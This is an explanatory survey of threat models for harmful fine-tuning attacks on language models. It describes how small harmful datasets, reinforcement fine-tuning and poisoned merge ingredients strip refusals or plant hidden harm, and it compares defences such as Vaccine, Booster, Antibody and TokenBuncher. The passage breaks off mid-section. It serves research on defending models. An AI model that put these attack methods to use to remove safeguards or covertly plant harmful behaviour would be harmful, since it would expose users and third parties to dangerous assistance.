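# Threat models for harmful fine-tuning attacks on language models

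## What is a harmful fine-tuning attack, and what does a threat model specify?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. It can happen by accident, when a developer trains a model for an ordinary task and the model loses part of its safety training. When someone does it on purpose, it is a harmful fine-tuning attack.

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences and disagree widely about how well they work, partly because their studies let the attacker do different things. A threat model specifies what the attacker in a given study wants, knows and controls, what resources they have, and what the defender can do and when. A safeguard that holds against a customer who can only upload a file may fail against someone who has the whole model on their own computer.

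### How training puts refusals in and takes them out

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict what comes next from the text so far. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a pretrained base model, which has learned a great deal, including dangerous material, but follows instructions badly. The developers then train it on sample instructions with good answers, and often on human judgements about which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Some of this material teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.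 A model that follows instructions but refuses harmful ones is called an aligned model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. The dataset most commonly consists of requests u, each paired with a desired answer a. The trainer looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes the sum of −log p(a | u; θ + Δθ) over all the pairs, where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the desired answer. The sum shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce those answers. This procedure is safety training if the answers are refusals, and harmful fine-tuning if they are helpful replies to harmful requests. Both use the same formula, which has no term that protects the refusals from later training.

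A trainer can change every weight, or save money with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, LoRA can add the product of two thin matrices to a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. At rank 16, one thin matrix is 4,096 × 16 and the other is 16 × 4,096. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

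Four papers from the autumn of 2023 showed that fine-tuning can undo safety training with few examples or little money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) subverted eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 100 examples and one hour on a graphics processor. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the Llama model's refusal rate to about 1% for under $200. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan and colleagues (2023) reached success rates of up to 95% with 340 examples.

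Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. At least one attack succeeded against each model while preserving most of its abilities.

A hundred fine-tuning examples can outweigh the hundred thousand or so used in safety training, most likely because safety training changes the model rather little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) bring together the main evidence in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. One group of researchers found that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Another traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. *Beyond Shallow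 Alignment* (2026) reviews related findings, under the name "shallow alignment", that refusal depends on a small part of the network and that much of its effect is on the first few tokens of the answer. If the model doesn't open with a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", little prevents it from complying.

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model changes during harmful fine-tuning. The researchers safety-trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then fine-tuned it to label the sentiment of short texts, with some harmful examples mixed in. The more harmful examples they added, the worse the model predicted the refusals from its safety training. In a related run on harmful data alone, it also got better at predicting harmful answers it had never seen. The model therefore forgets refusals and learns compliance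 in general, which is why a handful of examples on a few subjects can make it comply with harmful requests on others.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened after training on popular, benign instruction datasets. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation, using the example of a model fine-tuned on maths problems. The first training steps hardly move the weights in the directions that safety depends on, so the training looks safe. But the curvature of the training objective bends later steps towards those directions. If this is right, checking at the outset that a task is unrelated to safety does not reliably show that fine-tuning on it will be safe.

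### The parts of a threat model

The attacker usually wants a model that answers harmful requests and is otherwise as capable as before. Some studies set a more ambitious goal. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers attacked the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This tested how dangerous the model could become, which can't be measured by counting the harmful requests it no longer refuses.

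An attack also has a starting checkpoint, the weights from which training begins. Yang and colleagues attacked aligned models partly because pretrained base models follow instructions too poorly to be of much use to a malicious user. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) specifies each attacker by harmful data, training method and initial weights, and points out that the attacker a defender simulates before release may not resemble the real attacker afterwards.

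An attacker can control the training data without controlling the training procedure. In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies data and the provider trains and hosts the model. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, the customer can put anything in the dataset, including a chosen share p of harmful examples, but has no say in how the provider trains on it. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can control the training procedure too. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) let such an attacker choose the data, training objective, optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are, and when) and number of updates.

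The attack budget covers training steps, examples, computing power and the search for settings that work. Most threat models cap it. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) argues that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less. That paper limits the attacker to a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and around 100 harmful examples. The argument justifies having a cap, but hardly one that low, because training a model from scratch takes far more than that.

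A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Li and colleagues divide this into knowledge of the task and its data, the victim's training configuration, and the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can design around it. The threat model should state what the defender doesn't know as well. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the provider never sees the customer's data and does not know what fraction of it is harmful, so it cannot tailor the defence to the attack.

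A defender's options depend mostly on when it acts. Before fine-tuning, it can change the safety training so that refusals are harder to remove. During fine-tuning, it can filter the dataset or limit how far the weights move. Afterwards, it can inspect the model and try to repair it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can in principle do all of these, although Huang and colleagues note that providers are not usually expected to repeat the whole safety training after each job, because it costs too much and can harm performance on the customer's task. A company that publishes weights can act only before it releases them. Hossain and colleagues observe that only defences applied before fine-tuning work in both cases.

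### Four settings

These parts combine in many ways, but most of the research falls into four settings.

| Setting | Who trains | Who chooses the data | Who deploys the result | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data uploaded to a fine-tuning service | The provider | The customer, who may be the attacker | The provider, on its own servers | The provider, the users of the customer's product, and anyone the answers help to hurt |
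| Direct attack on released weights | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker, in private | Outsiders whom the attacker targets |
| Attack through an expert model | A developer trains for the task, then the attacker trains further | The developer for the task, the attacker for the harmful part | The attacker | Outsiders; also the expert's ordinary users, if the task training alone weakened its refusals |
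| Attack through a merge | The attacker trains one ingredient; nobody trains the merged model | The attacker, for that ingredient only | The victim who does the merging | The victim and the merged model's users |

An expert model is a complete model fine-tuned for one task or domain, such as medicine or programming. The word "expert" has a different meaning in "mixture-of-experts model", which is a single model in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that activates a few of them for each token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 among the models with this design. These sub-networks cannot answer a question on their own. One can fine-tune a model into an expert model whether or not it has a mixture-of-experts design.

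Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. Each model's task vector is its fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base model they share. Merging typically scales these task vectors and adds them to the base weights.

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model named Heron to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with ransomware, and has taken extra steps to make these refusals hard to remove through further training.

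Suppose the developer first offers Heron through a fine-tuning service, and a customer uploads a few thousand customer-support dialogues with some harmful examples among them. Besides relying on the hardened refusals, the developer can scan the file, choose cautious training settings, test the new model before serving it, and monitor its outputs. It can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs, with a date of January 6, 2027. According to a customer email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can keep training until then, and models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

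If the developer publishes Heron's weights instead, the hardening is the only one of those obstacles that remains. The attacker can download the model and train it on harmful data without the developer knowing. If the trained model still refuses harmful requests, the attacker has lost some computing time but can start again from the original file with different settings.

A medical software firm also downloads Heron, trains it on clinical notes with no harmful intent, and publishes the resulting model. Our attacker now starts from this medical version. The original developer hardened Heron's original weights, but the firm's training changed them. The hardening may not have survived that training, and we can't find out by testing the original Heron.

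Finally, a small company wants a model that is good at medicine, programming and Japanese, so it merges three Heron experts that it found online. The attacker published the programming one. Real developers do work like this. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese mathematics model that was merged from community models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls a single task vector and doesn't know the merging method, its settings or the other models being merged. The company can examine every expert and the merged model before it deploys anything, whereas Heron's developer could never examine a stranger's private copy.

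### Keeping the harmful model or planting it

In the direct attack, the person who removes the model's safeguards also wants its answers. They can test the model freely and don't need to deceive anyone, so a crude, obviously tampered model is good enough as long as it helps them.

Planting harmful behavior in a model that others will use is harder. In a merge, the attacker's contribution must perform its advertised task well enough that the victim wants it, pass any inspection by the victim, and keep its harmful effect through a merging process that the attacker cannot see. Zhang and colleagues include the first two requirements in the attacker's objectives and treat the third as the main technical problem. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes manipulated models that refuse harmful requests when tested alone and lose that safety only after merging. A company that tests each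 model before merging but not the merged model would miss this attack.

A fine-tuning service can receive harmful data from attackers and from customers who mean no harm. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who uploads harmful data to frame the provider, which can hardly disown harmful answers that come from its own servers. They think customers more often upload harmful examples unknowingly. The technical problem for the provider is much the same in both cases, except that a careless customer doesn't try to get around the filter.

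### Measuring success

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers harmfully. Some papers call it the harmful score. The test requests must differ from the attacker's training data, or the experiment would measure memorization. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore counts successes on a held-out set. It defines the defender's aim as keeping that count low after an attack on unknown data while preserving the model's usefulness. Another model usually judges the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5 and reported the share that received a 5.

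A yes-or-no count treats a vague, useless answer the same as a detailed one. Hossain and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The two measures are not interchangeable, because an average StrongREJECT score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully useful to a criminal or that all of them were half useful.

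Neither number is enough without a measure of capability, because training that removes a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities. When Hossain and colleagues retrained all of Qwen3-8B's weights and chose the attack settings for harmfulness alone, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with harmful requests but give little useful help. The paper's main results therefore include only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value, which for Qwen3-8B means staying above roughly 53%. Even under that rule, the most harmful attack on each of the 21 models produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

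Zloczower and colleagues include the same condition in the attacker's goal, so an attack fails if the model produces harmful text but loses its fluency or usefulness. A defender can therefore succeed either by keeping the model harmless or by ensuring that any attempt to make it harmful also ruins its fluency or usefulness.

For a hosted service, the capability that matters is often just accuracy on the customer's own task. Huang and colleagues found that this accuracy barely changed as the share of harmful data increased. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* includes preserving that accuracy in its definition of a successful attack, since a provider that checks only whether the customer's task still works won't detect the attack.

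## What can an attacker do by uploading data to a fine-tuning service?

A customer of a fine-tuning service sends the provider a file of n training examples. In their survey, Huang and colleagues formalize the attack as a file in which a share p of the examples (the harmful ratio) is harmful and the rest belong to the customer's ordinary task. If n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the file contains 100 harmful requests with compliant answers and 900 harmless examples. The provider controls everything else: the training algorithm and its settings, any filtering or editing of the file, and the servers that run the finished model.

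In the survey's threat model, the provider also has two datasets. One pairs harmful requests with refusals and is used for safety training. The other pairs harmful requests with harmful answers and is used to simulate attacks. This second dataset must not overlap with the customer's file, because any test would be meaningless if the provider knew the attack data in advance. A defence succeeds if the model gives few harmful answers after training and still learns the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. Setting p = 0 covers the case where a harmless file still weakens the model's refusals.

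### Why anyone would upload harmful data

Framing the provider is the more elaborate of the survey's two motives, since the customer would have to present the model's harmful answers as evidence that the provider broke the law. The survey gives California's SB 1047 as an example of a law that could make this worthwhile, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A more basic weakness is that the provider has the uploaded file and can point to the customer who trained the model to answer that way. The scheme might still embarrass a provider that had promised to screen its customers' data.

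Careless data collection is much more plausible. A firm that trains a model on its support logs or public forum posts will include some abuse and dangerous advice in the training data unless someone checks every line.

Another, simpler reason for a deliberate attack is that the attacker wants the model's help. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe adversaries who use fine-tuning interfaces to modify proprietary models whose weights they cannot obtain. This seems the most plausible malicious motive, at least while hosted models are more capable than those anyone can download. But every later request goes through the provider's servers, where the provider can read it and close the attacker's account.

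The uploader's motive matters to the defender mainly because it affects the harmful ratio, p. A careless customer's file probably has a low ratio, but a deliberate attacker can choose any ratio that gets past the provider's checks. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) argue in *Vaccine* that high ratios are less common because ordinary screening catches them more easily.

### An experiment with film reviews

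The survey's sentiment-labelling experiment takes its results from the Vaccine paper. The researchers started from the pretrained base model of Llama 2 7B and trained it to refuse harmful requests, using BeaverTails, a public collection of such requests with safe and unsafe answers. They aligned the model themselves instead of using Meta's aligned version so that they could later check it against the exact refusals it had learned. Then, acting as the customer, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Most came from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the rest were harmful examples from BeaverTails. To produce the harmful score, they gave the model 500 unseen harmful requests and used a moderation model to judge its answers.

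| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score with safety training | Harmful score without safety training | Sentiment accuracy with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 65.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 77.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 79.2% | 94.2% |

The accuracy column shows why this attack is hard to notice. Learning to answer dangerous questions hardly interferes with learning to label film reviews, so the model can learn both.

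The harmful examples added only about 11 points to the harmful score, because the safety-trained model already scored 48.6% with no harmful data in the file. Its safety training was evidently weak. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with the same base model and task, but with 5,000 refusals from an enriched version of BeaverTails. That model scored 1.3% at p = 0 and 61.7% at p = 0.2. The two models have almost the same final score, but the second experiment demonstrates the threat better because the harmful data accounts for nearly all of the harmful score.

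The researchers also measured what happened inside the model, in three ways.

- *Alignment loss* is the average of −log p(refusal | request) over the safety-training data. It is near zero when the model reliably predicts its old refusals, and the researchers detected the model's forgetting as a rise in this loss.
- *Harmful loss* is the same quantity for harmful answers. Its fall on unseen examples was the sign that the model was learning compliance in general. Training on film reviews alone raised it slightly.
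- *Embedding drift* compares the model before and after the customer's fine-tuning. The researchers fed both versions the same safety-training examples, recorded the outputs of the attention layers (the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens), and took the Euclidean distance between the two sets of outputs. This distance grew with p, as the alignment loss did.

In one run, the drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. Huang and colleagues conclude that the drift is the main reason the model stops refusing harmful requests. The timing is consistent with this, but another result in the same paper suggests that alignment loss is only loosely connected to behaviour. When they compared different strengths of their defence, two settings produced identical harmful scores of 54.4%, although their final alignment losses were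 0.0437 and 0.0075. A model can apparently have a lower loss on its original refusals and still comply with new harmful requests just as often. The survey leaves open whether every harmful fine-tuning attack causes drift.

### Before, during and after the customer's training

Vaccine is a defence applied during safety training, before the customer uploads data. At each training step, it finds the disturbance to the model's internal activations, within a fixed size limit, that would most increase the alignment loss, and then trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance. In the film-review experiment, it lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8% at p = 0.05, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% at p = 0.2. It doubled the time for each step of safety training, though the provider does this training only once for all its customers.

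Defences that act during fine-tuning include filtering the file, mixing refusals into it, and penalizing changes to the weights. The same paper tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that earlier training relied on. The harmful score stayed at 50.6% whatever the harmful ratio, but the penalty also made the model learn the customer's task less well. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% at p = 0 to 80.6% at p = 0.2, compared with about 94% for the undefended model.

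Filters miss some harmful examples and remove some harmless ones. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, filtering a file of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples would leave about 8 harmful ones and remove about 33 harmless ones. Harmful examples would then make up just under 1% of the remaining file, a share that barely changed the harmful score in the film-review experiment. But a file ten times as large with the same mix would still contain about 77 harmful examples after filtering. Qi and colleagues needed only ten to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, though those ten made up the whole file. Attackers can also disguise harmful data so that filters miss it.

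After fine-tuning, the provider can try to repair the model. Some methods delete the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers. Others compare aligned and unaligned versions of the base model to find which part of the customer's changes to undo. Repair is attractive because the provider doesn't need to know what was in the uploaded file.

Filters, penalties and repairs work only if the provider runs them, so they don't protect a downloaded copy of Heron. Defences like Vaccine are applied before fine-tuning, so researchers often present them as useful for open-weight models too, even when they have tested them only on a simulated fine-tuning service. These early defences also avoid the work that the other methods add to every fine-tuning job.

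### Booster's rehearsal of the attack

Booster changes the safety training as well, but it uses the provider's harmful dataset to simulate what an attacker would do. Let f(w) be the alignment loss at weights w, and h(w) the harmful loss on the provider's own harmful data. Ordinary safety training minimizes f(w). Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ].

The gradient ∇h(w) points in the direction that increases the harmful loss fastest, so a step in the opposite direction simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the step a fixed size, α. The term in square brackets is how much the simulated step reduces the harmful loss, and λ sets the weight given to this reduction.

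As an invented example, suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and one simulated step lowers it to 1.4. The fall is 0.6, so with λ = 5, the paper's default, the penalty is 3.0. At weights where the same step lowers the loss only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. For a small step, the fall is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖. Booster therefore steers training toward weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat, so the attacker's first step makes little progress.

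The penalty depends on how fast the harmful loss falls, not how high it is. In the paper's measurements, the harmful loss of Booster's model started fairly low and fell slowly, while the ordinary model's started high, dropped steeply, and finished well below Booster's after 2,000 steps. Booster leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place and slows its return.

The exact gradient of the penalty includes second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Booster omits them and updates the weights with ∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)], where w′ are the weights after the simulated step. Each update takes three gradient calculations instead of one. Safety training took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for the ordinary version.

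Huang and colleagues tested Booster with 1,000 film-review examples and obtained these harmful scores:

| Harmful ratio p | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.15 | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Booster's accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 92% and 94%. Booster also worked on other models at p = 0.1, reducing the harmful score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Google's Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. It reduced the harmful score least when the customer's task was general question answering, from 40.7% to 36.7%. This may be because general questions and answers look more like harmful ones than film reviews do.

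The strength of these attacks depends on the size of the uploaded file as well as the harmful ratio, p, so reporting only p is not enough. A file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.2 and a file of 2,000 with p = 0.1 both contain 200 harmful examples, but the harmful score of the Booster defence was 25.5% with the first and 33.6% with the second, which also involved twice as many training steps. With 2,500 examples at p = 0.1, Booster's score reached 50.9%. That was still well below the 75.3% for ordinary safety training, but about half of the answers were now harmful.

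The provider also has to tune Booster carefully. Increasing λ from 5 to 100 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 77.2%, and increasing the simulated step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised it to 72.4%. Rehearsing with 20 harmful examples left the score at 54.0%, while 50 brought it down to 5.1%. Those examples came from the same collection as the attacker's, so 50 may not be as effective against an attack that uses different data.

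### Later defences for the same setting

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, add a second layer of protection that works during the customer's fine-tuning. Their safety training also looks for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, but it adjusts the strength of the penalty at each step instead of fixing λ in advance. Then, when the customer's data arrives, the defence gives every example in a batch a weight according to the score

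r = log [ p(the customer's answer | request) / p(a generic refusal | request) ].

An aligned model gives a refusal high probability when the request is harmful, so r is low, whereas r is high for an ordinary maths question because a refusal is unlikely. The method exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights in each batch add up to one. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −3, the first would get about 99.3% of the weight and the second 0.7% (at the standard temperature of 1). The model's own probabilities therefore determine how much it learns from each example, and nobody has to delete any data. This works only as long as the model still gives refusals high probability on harmful requests, so the safety training also includes practice at refusing after a simulated harmful step.

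The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 1,000 examples. As p increased from 0.05 to 0.25, the harmful score rose from 10.7% to 27.9% with ordinary safety training and from 1.8% to 13.5% with Booster. With Antibody, it stayed between 0.9% and 1.3%. Antibody's accuracy on the maths problems averaged 15.1%, compared with 16.2% for Booster and 11.3% for ordinary safety training. Antibody again did worse on general question answering, where its harmful score was 24.2%, twice that of Lisa, an older defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety data.

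A breakdown at p = 0.2 indicates how much of this protection depends on the provider. Ordinary safety training gave a harmful score of 23.9%. Adding the flatness penalty reduced it to 13.0%, weighting the examples reduced it to 4.4%, and rehearsing refusals reduced it to 1.2%. Anyone training a downloaded copy could omit the weighting, so 13.0% is a better guide than 1.2% to the score they would get, though neither figure was measured in that setting.

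The same paper tested Vaccine under its own training recipe, and Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training on three of the four customer tasks. On film reviews with p = 0.2, the harmful score was 44.2% with Vaccine and 36.3% with ordinary safety training. The two teams' results differed this much even though neither used an unusual attack.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a workshop paper from November 2026, combines Vaccine and Booster in a single training step. The step calculates the refusal gradient while perturbing the model's activations, as Vaccine does, and adds Booster's correction. The paper states the usual threat model, in which a small proportion of harmful examples is hidden in the data for an ordinary task. However, its experiment uses only 500 harmful examples as attack data, so the harmful ratio p is 1 and there is no customer task on which to measure accuracy.

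After this attack, the combined defence refused 20% of harmful requests, Vaccine alone refused 30%, and Booster alone refused 50%. All three had refused every harmful request before the attack. On OpenAI's moderation score, where lower is safer, the combination scored best at 0.315, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster. The researchers suggest that Vaccine's mechanism mainly makes the content of answers safer, while Booster's preserves explicit refusals.

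That idea is interesting, but the experiment is too small to support it. There were ten test requests, so the gap between 20% and 50% is only three answers. In a repeat run, the combined defence refused 40% instead of 20%. The researchers acknowledge these limits and the lack of an undefended model for comparison. They also set λ to 0.001, whereas the original Booster paper used 5 and found that even 0.1 left a much higher harmful score. At such a low setting, the "Booster-only" model may differ little from one with ordinary safety training, and there is no way to tell without an undefended model.

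### What a low harmful score tells the provider

A fine-tuning provider can run exactly the recipe it tested. If Heron's developer finds that a defence holds for 20 passes through 1,000 examples, it can refuse longer jobs. A low harmful score under a fixed recipe is therefore real evidence of safety for a hosted service, but not for released weights.

The evidence still covers a narrow range. The main Booster and Antibody experiments used at most 2,500 examples, harmful ratios up to 0.25, LoRA, models with seven to nine billion parameters, and a small learning rate. Huang and colleagues explain that they chose a small learning rate for their film-review experiment partly because it did not raise the harmful score much, and that a commercial provider would prefer it for the same reason. This is sensible for a provider, but it means that part of the measured safety comes from the small learning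 rate and would disappear with a larger one.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data and the learning rate. Booster's harmful score rose considerably between 10 and 100 passes, and it rose quickly with the learning rate. Antibody's score stayed below 10% in the first test, and in the second Antibody began to fail seriously only at ten times the default learning rate. Someone training released weights can change both settings. A hosted service may also let customers choose some training settings. Qi and colleagues could choose the number of passes when they used OpenAI's service, so the formal model, in which the customer controls only the data, gives an attacker less control than at least one real product does.

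### Services that hand over more of the training

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer control over the goal of training. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can also set some training options. OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files before a job can proceed.

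The harmful ratio p doesn't adequately describe an attack when a grader scores the model's outputs, because the uploaded file doesn't need to include answers. A provider has to assess both the prompts and the behavior the grader rewards.

Feng and colleagues compared harmful reinforcement learning with harmful supervised fine-tuning on equal hardware and for similar lengths of time. On Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning raised the harmful score on one set of dangerous requests from 6% to 79%, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 89%. The most harmful supervised run reached 68% and cut GSM8K accuracy to 49%. They trained downloaded weights, so no provider screened the prompts or the grader, and an attack through a hosted service might be less effective. The result still matters to providers because reinforcement learning can produce a model that is both more compliant with harmful requests and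 more competent than one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

In the paper's tests, defences against supervised attacks gave little protection against reinforcement learning. RepNoise reduced the harmful score by 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%. The paper's own defence, TokenBuncher, reduced it by 52.4%. It trains the model to give nearly the same response each time to a harmful request. Reinforcement learning works by favouring the better-scoring answers in a sample, so it needs some variety among them. If the model always refuses in the same way, there is no better-scoring answer to favour.

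OpenAI is withdrawing its own fine-tuning service in stages, ending in January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner, because the guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

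Other companies offer similar products. Feng and colleagues (November 2026) name Amazon Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning and Thinking Machines' Tinker. Tinker gives customers more control than a service that accepts a file or a grader. Customers write the training loop themselves, including the objective and the order of the steps, and Thinking Machines runs the calculations on its hardware.

A customer with that much control can do most of what someone with downloaded weights can do: train for longer, change the objective, and start again if an attempt fails. A defence that relies on a fixed training recipe therefore offers little protection. The provider can still inspect the data passing through its machines, stop a job, and suspend the account. If it also lets the customer download the trained weights, it loses control over how they use the model, so checks during training are its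 last chance to intervene.

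## What kind of attacker do defences for open-weight models assume?

Defences for open-weight models assume an attacker who has the defended weights and controls every part of the training. The developer has to build the defence before releasing the model, because it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender can't secure the model by putting more computing power into the defence, because the attacker sets a compute budget afterwards and can train for longer. The protection has to hold at larger budgets than those the defender used to build and test it.

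The developer still has to assume some kind of attacker, because training a defence into the model requires an objective that represents what the attacker will do later. Most of these defences differ in how they represent the attacker's actions.

### Four conditions for a successful defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, describes an attacker who has plenty of harmful examples and enough computing power to fine-tune a model, but not enough to train one from scratch. The paper calls a model immunized against this attacker if it meets four conditions.

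- *Resistance.* The defender picks a measure of harmfulness, f, and the highest value it will accept, φ. Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ after any number of training steps, so no budget is large enough. Weak resistance means only that crossing φ takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- *Stability.* Before any attack, the defended model performs about as well on ordinary tasks as the undefended one.
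- *Generalization.* A defence built with one set of harmful examples also resists training on a separate set. The two sets may cover the same kind of harm (in-domain) or different kinds (cross-domain), as when the defender uses toxic text and the attacker uses dangerous questions and answers.
- *Trainability.* People can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, and it takes them roughly as many steps as before.

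The paper treats trainability, meaning that the defended model can still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks, as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is safe from harmful fine-tuning. But many people who wanted to fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes would then want to remove the defence, and some of them would publish the undefended model.

Suppose Heron's developer sets φ at a harmful score of 10%, and the score is 2% at release, 9% after 1,000 steps of harmful training and 11% after 1,200. Heron has weak resistance against an attacker who can run only 1,000 steps, but none against one who can run 1,200. The definition doesn't specify which of these attackers the developer should worry about. For strong resistance, the paper suggests cryptographic methods that stop anyone from modifying the weights without authorization, a different kind of technology from the training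 methods most researchers have pursued.

The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. It also excludes attackers who could train a model from scratch, leaving them to the regulation of computing power.

### Two strategies and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by how they try to make the attacker fail. Twelve use anchoring, which aims to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, where the model may learn to comply with harmful requests but its general abilities collapse as it does so.

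The same paper reduces the fifteen training objectives to four templates. In all four, θ is the model's weights. The harmful loss L_h is again the average prediction loss on compliant answers to harmful requests, and the capability loss L_c is the same quantity for ordinary tasks. The alignment loss L_align is broader here than in the Vaccine and Booster experiments because it adds L_c to the loss on refusals, so a low value means that the model is both safe and useful. The developer sets the coefficients λ, α and β to balance the terms.

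**Robust-alignment basin.** The developer minimizes

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ).

Defences in this group train the model to withstand the most damaging change δ in Δ, the set of changes to the model that the developer plans for. Vaccine prepares for changes to the internal activations, while other methods prepare for changes to the weights. These defences assume that the attacker makes a bounded change, but a real attacker can go beyond the limits of Δ, which the developer chose without knowing how far anyone would go.

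**Harmful-information removal.** The developer minimizes

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h).

The minus sign makes training push the harmful loss up. D_h is the defender's collection of harmful examples, and R_purge is a penalty that stays high as long as the model's activations on those examples carry useful structure. This protects against an attacker who needs the representations that were in the model when the developer purged it. But the attacker's own dataset contains harmful answers too, and a model can build new representations from them if it trains on enough of them. (Filtering the pretraining data pursues the same end from the other side, by keeping the information out from the start.)

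**Look-ahead defence.** The developer minimizes

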